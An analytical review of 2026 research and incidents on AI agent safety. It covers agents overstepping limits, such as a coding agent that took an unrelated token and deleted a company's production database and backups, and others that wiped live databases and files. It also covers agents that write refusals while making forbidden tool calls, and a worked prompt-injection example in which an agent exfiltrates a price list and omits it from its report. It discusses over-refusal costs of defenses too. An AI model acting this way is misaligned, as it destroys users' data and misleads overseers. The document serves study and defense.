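| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, all requests | Conditioned divergence |
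|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Dividing by the number of chat refusals keeps a model that rarely refuses from distorting the result. But the formula counts only changes for the worse, so it omits requests that the model helped with in chat but handled safely with tools. Mistral-7B failed to refuse more than half of the harmful requests in chat, yet made unsafe calls on only 35% of them with tools. Gemma and Command-R show the same pattern. Failing to refuse and making a forbidden call are different failures, so these figures don't prove that tools made the three models safer. They do show that a model can have a positive conditioned divergence and still fail less often overall with tools.

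Command-R's score was also low because it did not use tools often, even for harmless requests. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The prompts also differ between modes, as only the tool prompts mention tools, and they name specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this wording from the effect of having tools. The extra pressure raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen but left it unchanged in Llama and Command-R.

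### Refusing in words while making the call

An agent can also write a refusal and make the forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) built a benchmark for this and tested six models that counted as frontier models in February 2026, three American (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5). The tests covered six regulated fields, from pharmaceuticals to infrastructure, and produced 17,420 usable data points. In one pharmaceutical case, a model wrote that it "must follow data protection protocols" while calling tools to fetch and export the protected data.

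The models' standing instructions had a large effect on how often they made forbidden calls. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided every forbidden call in 80% of the runs that requested something forbidden, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Instructions to check authorisation before acting raised this rate for all six models, including from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude did this in 7% of the runs where it refused. Under the instructions to check authorisation, there were still 219 runs across the six models, about 5%, in which a model refused in writing but made a forbidden call.

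Claude's lead is hard to interpret because it called no tools in 74% of the runs with neutral instructions. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is not better at following policy. But a safe model should make no call when someone asks for forbidden data, so excluding runs without calls removes proper refusals as well as general reluctance. Comparing how often each model used its tools on legitimate requests would help distinguish the two.

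A model can make a forbidden call and then refuse in writing without contradicting itself. For example, it might look up a record, see that it is confidential and decline to reveal it. If the lookup itself was forbidden, that is still a violation, but it does less damage than disclosing the record. If the tool deletes records, declining after the call would not help.

Smaller models show the same mismatch. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use particular pages for harmful purposes. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful calls. Mistral-7B also had the reverse problem. When it made no call, it often gave a harmful answer from what it had learned in training. It called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, so it would have looked like the safest of the seven if only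 calls were counted.

The GAP benchmark shows that a monitor which reads only the model's messages can miss forbidden actions. Every run had tools, so the benchmark can't show whether the same models would have refused more often without them.

### Attempted and completed violations

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a payment to get around the limit. The requests were ordinary instructions to move money, with no attempt to trick the model. Some added pressure, such as an emergency or a claim to speak for an administrator.

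In one example, the user asks for a $2,000 transfer and describes it as an internal correction. The model refuses and cites the limit when it has no tools, but sends $1,000 twice when it has them.

| Pressure in the request | Llama, written violations in chat | Llama, forbidden transfers with tools | Mistral, written violations in chat | Mistral, forbidden transfers with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
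| None | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
| Ambiguous description | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The paper reports that forbidden transfers rose from 0% to as much as 85% once the models had tools. But a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the 0% was guaranteed. Comparing the transfers with written violations in chat, such as advice on how to break the limit, is fairer though still inexact. By that comparison, Llama's behavior changed a great deal. Mistral's changed in most situations but not in emergencies, where both rates are 18%. Mistral's written violations also contradict the abstract, which says both models complied perfectly in chat.

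Yu and colleagues also tried to separate attempted violations from completed ones by using one version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers and another that let them through. When requests needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases with blocking and completed one in 41% of cases without it. The researchers attribute the difference to the blocking, but that can't be right, because the 41% comes from runs in which the bank blocked nothing.

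The exact factor of two may result from how the runs were counted. The paper reports 50 runs for each version of the bank, but 100 for this comparison. If 41 of the 50 runs in each version contained a violation, violations would be attempted in 82 of 100 runs and completed in 41, without any difference in Llama's behaviour. The paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

A sound measure records both outcomes in the same run. The GAP benchmark comes closer because it logs each forbidden call before deciding whether to block it. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often the six models attempted forbidden calls, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points. Under neutral instructions, blocking reduced the share of runs in which personal data appeared in the model's reply, by 6 to 31 points.

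Recording forbidden attempts matters even when a filter blocks nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 such attempts a month and the filter stops 99.9%. A company that records only the successful attempts sees one incident a month and may conclude that the agent behaves well. If an update disables the filter for a day, about 33 attempts succeed.

### What leading models did under better controls

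Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison of commercial models in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, such as "How can I do this?" with a picture of a pickpocket. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools to zoom in on images, label them, read their text and run code on them.

All 11 models answered a larger share of harmful requests when they had tools. The increase was 2.3 to 5.2 percentage points in the five proprietary models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, went from 20.8% to 25.5%, which is almost a quarter more failures. Some open models worsened much more, by 40 or 80 points.

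To check whether their prompts had caused the change, the researchers also repeated the test on the proprietary models with short and long instructions, with and without tools. Tools added 3.8 points with the short instructions and 4.2 with the long ones, while changing the instructions alone made a difference of at most half a point. The content of the tool results also mattered little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image had almost the same effect as a real one.

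One proposed explanation is that tool results weaken the original request's influence on the model. Failures rose with the number of tool calls, and repeating the request just before the final answer reduced them by 7.6% on average. The link with the number of calls is weak evidence, because a model that decides to refuse doesn't need to keep calling tools, so the decision to help could cause the extra calls. The effect of repeating the request is more convincing because the researchers controlled whether it was repeated.

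None of these tools could move money or delete a record, and Takehi and colleagues judged the harm in the written answer. Their results show that tools can weaken refusal even when the model takes no action outside the conversation. The study didn't measure how often a leading model would carry out a harmful action that it had refused to discuss. Google's built-in image agent for Gemini 3 Flash had a larger increase, from 33.1% to 48.2%, but the researchers couldn't control its tools or instructions.

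There is less evidence about how leading models act. The ICML study's 10.9-point drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a comparison that changed the wording, and the GAP benchmark had no chat condition for comparison. Averages can also hide opposite effects. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu et al., 2026) studied systems in which a planner passes work to other agents. For GPT, the overall effect was close to zero, but only because the planner's refusals offset an increase in failures from rewording the requests.

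### How tool descriptions weaken refusal

Models seem to act unsafely even when they can recognise the danger. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested mostly 2024 models on 328 risky situations. When asked directly, the models recognised more than 98% of the risks, but when they had to choose the next action, they acted safely in fewer than 26% of cases. The researchers had selected situations in which other agents had already done something risky, so the 26% figure understates how often agents act safely in ordinary work.

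Similarly, Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from the internal activity of their eight models whether a request was harmful, both in chat and with tools. With tools, however, the signal of harm had to be much stronger before a model refused.

Researchers measure such signals with a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusal. Each new request then gets a refusal score:

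s = (h · r) ÷ ‖r‖

Here h is the list of numbers for the request, r is the refusal direction and ‖r‖ is its length. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the direction were (3, 4), its length would be 5, and a request at (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2. A higher score means the model's activity looks more like its usual response to harmful requests.

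In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this score to find out which part of an agent's input weakens refusal. They paired 400 harmful requests with harmless versions that differed as little as possible. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat but only 3% as an agent. Its refusal scores also became worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. In chat, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 92.7% of the time. With the full agent input, this fell to 74.0% (chance is 50%).

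The researchers then built up the agent's input piece by piece. Describing the model's role as an agent left the figure at 93.3%, and adding instructions for using tools lowered it to 89.1%. Adding the tool descriptions lowered it to 74.0%, which was most of the fall. The figure stayed at 91.6% for a chat prompt padded to about the same length, so length was not the main cause.

Next, they separated the effect of the tool descriptions' meaning from the effect of their format. Agents normally receive these descriptions as schemas, with nested fields and data types. The schema for a database tool might include `{"name": "run_query", "parameters": {"query": {"type": "string"}}}`, while a plain version would begin `run_query(query)` and explain the tool in words. Rewriting the schemas as plain text raised the figure from 74.0% to 88.5%. Keeping the schema but replacing its words with nonsense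 raised it only to 77.6%. Two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern.

Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use may be responsible. This training includes many examples in which a schema comes before an action, so the format itself may prompt models to act. In Llama, switching from plain text to a schema moved the internal activity for harmful requests away from the refusal direction at every layer.

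To test whether this shift affects behaviour, the researchers subtracted it from Llama's activity while the model generated its reply. The refusal rate rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much cut harmful calls to 2.5% but left 77.5% of the outputs unusable. The shift therefore contributes to harmful calls in this model, but subtracting it is too crude to be a fix.

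### SafeKeep

The same researchers built a remedy called SafeKeep, which needs no access to a model's internal activity. Before an agent acts, the model reads the request with the tool descriptions in plain text and decides whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If so, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal. Otherwise, the request goes to the ordinary agent with the original tool schemas.

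In tests on Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6%. It also cut the success rate of prompt injections from 25.6% to 2.5%. A version that made the same safety check but kept the schemas refused only 45.0% of harmful requests, so replacing the schemas with plain text accounts for much of the improvement.

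SafeKeep doesn't help every model equally. GPT-5.4-mini refused 57.4% of harmful requests with it, but 66.4% when the safety check used schemas. On average, about three in ten harmful requests still got through with SafeKeep.

SafeKeep also has a downside for legitimate users. The paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 60.9% to 79.6% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Combined with the refusal rates, these figures imply that accuracy on harmless requests fell from about 98% to 89%. A company might accept that drop for an agent that can make payments, but users of a coding agent might not want to lose nearly one task in ten.

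### How much the refusal direction explains

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same kind of direction in their five models and found a weaker link. Tool access lowered activity along this direction in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. Lower activity helped predict unsafe tool calls in all five.

They then restored activity along this direction to its chat level during tool use. This eliminated only 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R, too few for the direction to explain the whole gap in those models. In Gemma, it eliminated 90%. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one. When the model still made a call, that call was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

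Measurement problems may partly explain this result. Removing a true refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but Qwen and Gemma refused more when theirs was removed. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves the model's response to harmless prompts largely intact. The directions may be imperfect estimates of the refusal signal, in which case restoring them would understate the signal's importance. Refusal may also depend on several directions.

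The two studies are compatible. Pan and colleagues showed that one change of format can weaken refusal in small models, and that reversing its effect inside the model prevents some harmful tool calls. They did not show that this accounts for every failure. Outside researchers cannot run the same internal tests on most commercial models because the developers keep the weights private.

### Is refusal training the wrong remedy?

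Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that better refusal training would not solve the problem. In chat, they say, the harm is in the text. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold them. But the harm of an action depends on whether the user had the authority to order it. The call "delete_user(7731)" might be routine maintenance or sabotage, and a model can't tell which from the call alone.

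They propose judging an action by three tests, all of which it must pass:

- It accomplishes what the user intended.
- It uses no more authority than the user granted.
- It does not serve a malicious request or follow instructions that an outsider has slipped in.

Li and Zhao call an action that passes all three tests "action alignment". A refusal score can't capture the second test. Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy one folder. One does it with access to only that folder, and the other does it with access to the whole account. Both get full marks for complying with a harmless request, although the second agent used far more authority than it needed.

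Their evidence comes from three of their earlier papers. In one, models trained to resist prompt injection failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without this training. The trained models also carried out disguised requests to delete accounts 78% of the time, while the original model refused. In another, models with no such training often chose tools with more authority than the task required. The researchers conclude that training cannot make a model's actions safe, and that software outside the model should enforce least privilege by checking every action against the authority the user granted.

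The argument about measurement is convincing. A test that records only whether the model refused doesn't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one. Given a request such as "remove our inactive customers", an agent should neither refuse nor delete everyone who matches a rough guess.

The claim that training cannot help is too strong. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and then gave them tools. In three cases, the models made harmful tool calls less often and still used tools normally for harmless requests. The improvement was incomplete and came from a single training run in each case, but there would have been none if training could not help. In Li and Zhao's own example, too, the original model refused to delete the account, so its training had already given it some useful judgment about actions.

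A tool call doesn't reveal what the user has authorised, but a developer can state the limits in the model's instructions. Yu and colleagues told their models about a $1,000 limit, and Llama broke it anyway, so missing information can't explain that failure. Because stating the limit was not enough, the result supports enforcing it outside the model.

Outside checks can also fail, because a malicious user may have all the authority an action requires. If someone asks an agent to send fraudulent emails from their own account, a check on authority would let the emails through. Only a judgment about the request's content or purpose could stop them. Li and Zhao include malicious requests in their third test, but comparing an action with the user's permissions can't detect them. Refusal therefore remains necessary for deliberate misuse, while outside checks are better suited to agents that exceed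 their authority during legitimate work.

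## What happens when an agent errs with real access?

An agent can do serious damage during legitimate work, even when no one intends harm. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that weekend, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. The hosting company, Railway, later published its own account. Crane and Railway agree about the command that did the damage but differ on permissions and backups.

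### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they go live. It ran into a credential mismatch and, although nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from Railway.

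The agent looked for a token it could use to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The volume held the production database, which customers relied on. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

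PocketOS's routine backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the production volume immediately. Crane had written that every Railway token carries full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

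Abdelwahab also says that the deletion made the routine backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but the weekend and the time spent on manual work were still lost.

The details about the staging task, the credential mismatch and the unrelated file come from Crane's account. Railway could see the command that reached its API, but it could not independently see the agent's session. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

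Crane also published what the post calls the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote the explanation afterwards and it may be a plausible story rather than an account of what produced the command. A full log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence.

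### The missing limits

At each step, a limit outside the model could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

| Step | Whose account | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch and looks for a way round it | Crane | A harness that stops and asks the user when access fails |
| It takes a token from an unrelated file | Crane, though Railway confirms that the token was on the machine | A sandbox that opens only the files the task needs |
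| The token works on the production volume | Both | A token that can manage web addresses but cannot delete volumes |
| The API deletes the volume immediately | Both | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had |
| The routine backups go too | Both, though Railway says they only looked unavailable | Backups that the same command cannot affect |

Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" for the token is doubtful. The narrower tokens in Railway's post are limited by where they work, but they don't separate managing web addresses from deleting storage volumes. A token for managing the live service's web addresses would need access to production, so it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Crane asks for tokens that are also limited by operation, which would have closed this gap.

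PocketOS did have written rules. The one the agent quoted in its confession forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, unless the user asks for them. That rule doesn't mention databases. A written rule covers only the dangers its author thought of, and the model may break it anyway.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups. It also encourages customers to use its own agent, which is supposed to hold destructive changes for the user to review. In a short post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports asking that agent to analyse a connection error and losing a database and the disk that held it. The customer doesn't say whether they approved the change.

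### Mistaking live systems for test copies

Two other accidents in 2026 began with a similar confusion. In July, a developer gave an agent running Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, to run a command called "migrate diff". The command can use a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma wipes before rebuilding it. The agent gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

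Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those with users and reviews. Two were not recreated because Prisma rebuilt the database from outdated files that didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The command's name suggests a harmless comparison, so a filter looking for words such as "delete" might have let it through.

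In September, a developer asked Claude Code to repair some software by working on copies of the files and leaving the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven tasks went well. In the last one, the test copy contained 614 links to the developer's working folders. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files. The developer had wanted only about 7,300 of them deleted. The other 48,218 were live files, which the agent deleted in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

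Both stories come from the developers' own Reddit posts, and the September post has since disappeared. The details are specific enough to explain how each accident could happen, but neither story has a second account like the one Railway provided for PocketOS.

In all three cases, nothing in the command marked the target as live. A volume's identifier, a database address and a linked folder can look the same whether they lead to test data or to a company's only copy. The developer in September had stated the right boundary, but links on the computer led outside it. Tom's Hardware reported a related mistake in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, where the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup.

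In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that Replit's chief executive responded publicly. Labelling the database as live wouldn't have been enough, because the freeze already prohibited changes to it. Read-only access during the freeze would have prevented the deletion.

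### Authority, backups and speed

The agents also had more authority than their tasks required. The PocketOS agent got it from a forgotten token, while the website's developer granted it directly. The September agent needed to delete files in a test folder, but it could also delete files elsewhere on the computer. Removing forgotten tokens would therefore have prevented only one of these three accidents.

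*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined a larger set of reports, covering 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems. In 42% of them, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, for example to system files or personal documents. Deletions made up 39% of the cases, and overwrites or other writes to files made up 44%.

As with PocketOS, the agent in the September incident could reach the backups. It also deleted the file contents that Git had stored, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

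The agents worked too fast for anyone to step in. The September agent deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. A computer carries out a person's deletion command just as quickly, but an agent may run a command that nobody has read. Watching the screen then offers little protection, because the damage is complete before the user understands what is happening.

Some accidents do their damage slowly, however. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and duplicated services the developer already had. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for work that should have cost about $30. A spending limit would have helped, but a 48-hour delay would not have.

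### Deciding which cases count

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a television series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that someone had deleted the series by mistake and a backup had failed, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but TV4 postponed the premiere to 2027 so that the series could be edited again. Although TV4 conducted the investigation itself, no published evidence contradicts its findings, so the case shouldn't be counted as an accident caused by an agent.

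First reports can also outlast corrections. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident tracker, lists "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. Anyone who builds a collection of incidents from such trackers may copy the error.

The best-known collection of these incidents, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), seems to contain an error. The report, from the data security company Cyera, states that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but Crane and Railway both say that Railway recovered it.

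Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker. They counted 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code.

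The report's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, a total that matches neither 188 nor 344. The collection also includes cases that have little to do with an agent's mistake. In one, a company's customer service chatbot exposed records because the database behind it was publicly accessible.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series of articles written to promote the launch of Agent Guardian, a product Cyera sells. Cyera gains if the problem looks large, and it chose which cases to include. This doesn't make the cases false, and many have public sources that a reader can check.

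Al Hasan and Biswas, two academic researchers, used a more transparent method. They collected 16,586 issues that users had filed on the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, which three people reviewed, confirming 547 safety failures. The researchers rated 326 of the failures high or critical, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software.

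The 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues, but people open an issue when something goes wrong and rarely when an agent finishes its work properly. They are also more likely to report a deleted database than an untidy file. The collection is therefore good evidence of the kinds of failure that happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often a task ends in one.

### Why a rate needs every task

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of tasks:

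Accident rate = accidents ÷ all tasks, including those that went well

Incident collections count accidents but not the total number of tasks, so they can't provide a rate. If Cyera's 188 cases came from a million tasks, the rate would be about 1 in 5,300, but if they came from a billion, it would be about 1 in 5.3 million. Cyera's count is also incomplete because, as Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge, companies often keep such accidents quiet.

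Trends are also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks agents performed. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They call the trend alarming but also link it to the wide adoption of coding agents. If accidents quadrupled while the number of tasks grew tenfold, the risk per task would fall by 60%. More people would still suffer accidents, so both the total number of accidents and the rate per task matter.

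### A study with a denominator

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, most recorded in 2025 and early 2026. They used a language model to search each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a second check removed poorly supported claims, 16,118 episodes remained.

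In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 1,361 episodes caused easily reversible damage, about one for every 15 sessions. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, roughly one for every 1,870 sessions. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted work that the developer hadn't yet saved to it. In another, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation.

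The figure of 1 in 1,870 is the closest thing to a measured rate of serious accidents, but it is very uncertain. Because it is based on only 11 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,700. The severity labels are a bigger problem, because a model assigned them and its labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. If 1% of the damage labelled easy to reverse was actually hard to reverse, the count would rise from 11 to about 25.

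The sample probably leaves out many serious accidents. It comes from developers who chose to make their logs public, and it underrepresents private company systems. An episode counted only if the developer objected during the recorded session, so the sample would miss an accident if the developer restored a backup without comment or discovered an oversized cloud bill six months later.

The study also supports the link between how far damage spreads and how hard it is to reverse. Of the damage that was easy to reverse, 76% affected code or the task at hand and 3% affected outside systems. Of the 11 cases that were hard to reverse, five affected outside systems and four affected the wider project. Command-line agents damaged outside systems in 7.8% of their damaging episodes, compared with 1.6% for agents in code editors. But the agents and the work also differed between the two settings, so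 the setting may not be the cause.

Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while Cyera's count rose. Better agents may explain some of the decline, but so may a change in the sample. Command-line sessions became more common towards the end of that period, and they had fewer than half as many episodes per message as sessions in code editors. But the share of episodes in which an agent broke an explicit instruction increased.

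The companies that run agents are best placed to produce a more reliable accident rate. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to study how people use the product. At a rate of 1 in 1,870, those sessions would contain about 214 accidents that were hard to reverse, more than Cyera found worldwide in almost three years. Most would be too small to reach the news. The comparison is only illustrative because the samples and definitions differ, but it suggests that public collections could miss nearly all such accidents.

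### Laboratory rates and blocked attempts

Benchmarks have complete counts, but their rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because designers choose the tasks and a run can break a rule without causing any loss. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file management tasks. The same models behaved very differently in different harnesses, so even the benchmark rate depends on the harness as well as the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark in which 66% of 6,560 runs completed the task but showed a sign of unsafe behaviour, and warns that this "is not a production incident rate".

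Logs from real work can show attempts that never became accidents. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer examined 74 Claude Code sessions from September and October 2026. The agent issued 19 commands to delete a folder and its contents, and a guard program blocked 13 of them. The guard program also blocked all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. Many folder deletions are routine cleanup, so the 19 commands can't all be counted as near-accidents.

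Deciding whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace would also require knowing how often people make the same mistakes, which none of these studies measures. If TV4's investigation is right, a person with access to the server can lose an entire television series when the backup has failed, with no agent involved.

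## How can outsiders misuse an agent's access?

Outsiders can misuse an agent's access by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. They don't need a password because the agent already has access. In 2026 tests, the success rate of these attacks ranged from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the kind of access and how hard the attacker tried.

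Prompt injection works because a language model takes instructions and data through the same channel. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all end up in one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. Nothing in this sequence marks which tokens carry authority, according to a passage Willison (2025) quoted that October. A developer can put markers around a document or tell the model to give the user priority, but an attacker can write the same markers or claim the same priority.

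Hidden instructions in a web page are usually just a nuisance when a chat assistant reads them. The assistant's summary of the page may be wrong or advertise a product, but a person still has to act on it. The exception is a chat product that loads images from the web. An attacker can get the model to put private text from the conversation into an image's address, and loading the image then sends the text out. Willison lists 14 attacks on AI products between April 2023 and February 2025, and reports that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

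### One poisoned document

Suppose the company with 2,500 customers connects an agent to its shared files and email. A supplier sends a proposal in which someone has hidden instructions, and the manager asks the agent to summarise it and reply with any questions.

1. The agent opens the proposal, and the harness adds the whole text to the context, including the hidden part.
2. The model produces a tool call to open a confidential price list. The file system allows this because the agent's account may read that folder.
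3. The harness adds the price list to the same context.
4. The model produces another call, which emails the prices to an outside address. The mail server accepts it because the agent may send email for the manager.
5. The agent gives the manager an accurate summary of the proposal and doesn't mention the price list.

Every permission check in this chain passes. The outsider has used the manager's authority without stealing a credential. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. Given the same proposal, a chat assistant could only have written a bad summary, because it would never have had the price list in its context.

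An attacker doesn't have to choose a specific victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and target every agent that summarises it. Even if an attack works only once in a thousand attempts, sending it to a million such agents would compromise about 1,000 of them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

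The theft of the price list was possible only because the agent had access to private data, read untrusted content and could send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people to avoid it entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

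- **A:** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file or a database. An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or another reliable check.

Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant comply with its rule. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes its exposure to untrusted input. It could work in a test environment, which removes its access to sensitive data. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts its ability to communicate with outsiders.

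The two rules treat some agents differently.

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside email and private files, and sends email | Forbids it | Requires supervision | Theft of the files |
| Reads outside email and can delete customer records, but cannot send anything | Allows it | Requires supervision | Loss of the records |
| Reads web pages and edits a public website, with no private data | Allows it | Allows it | A defaced website |
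| Reads outside email and private files, but cannot send or change anything | Allows it | Allows it | False statements in its summaries |
| Reads only the company's own files and changes its live systems | Allows it | Allows it | The agent's own mistakes |

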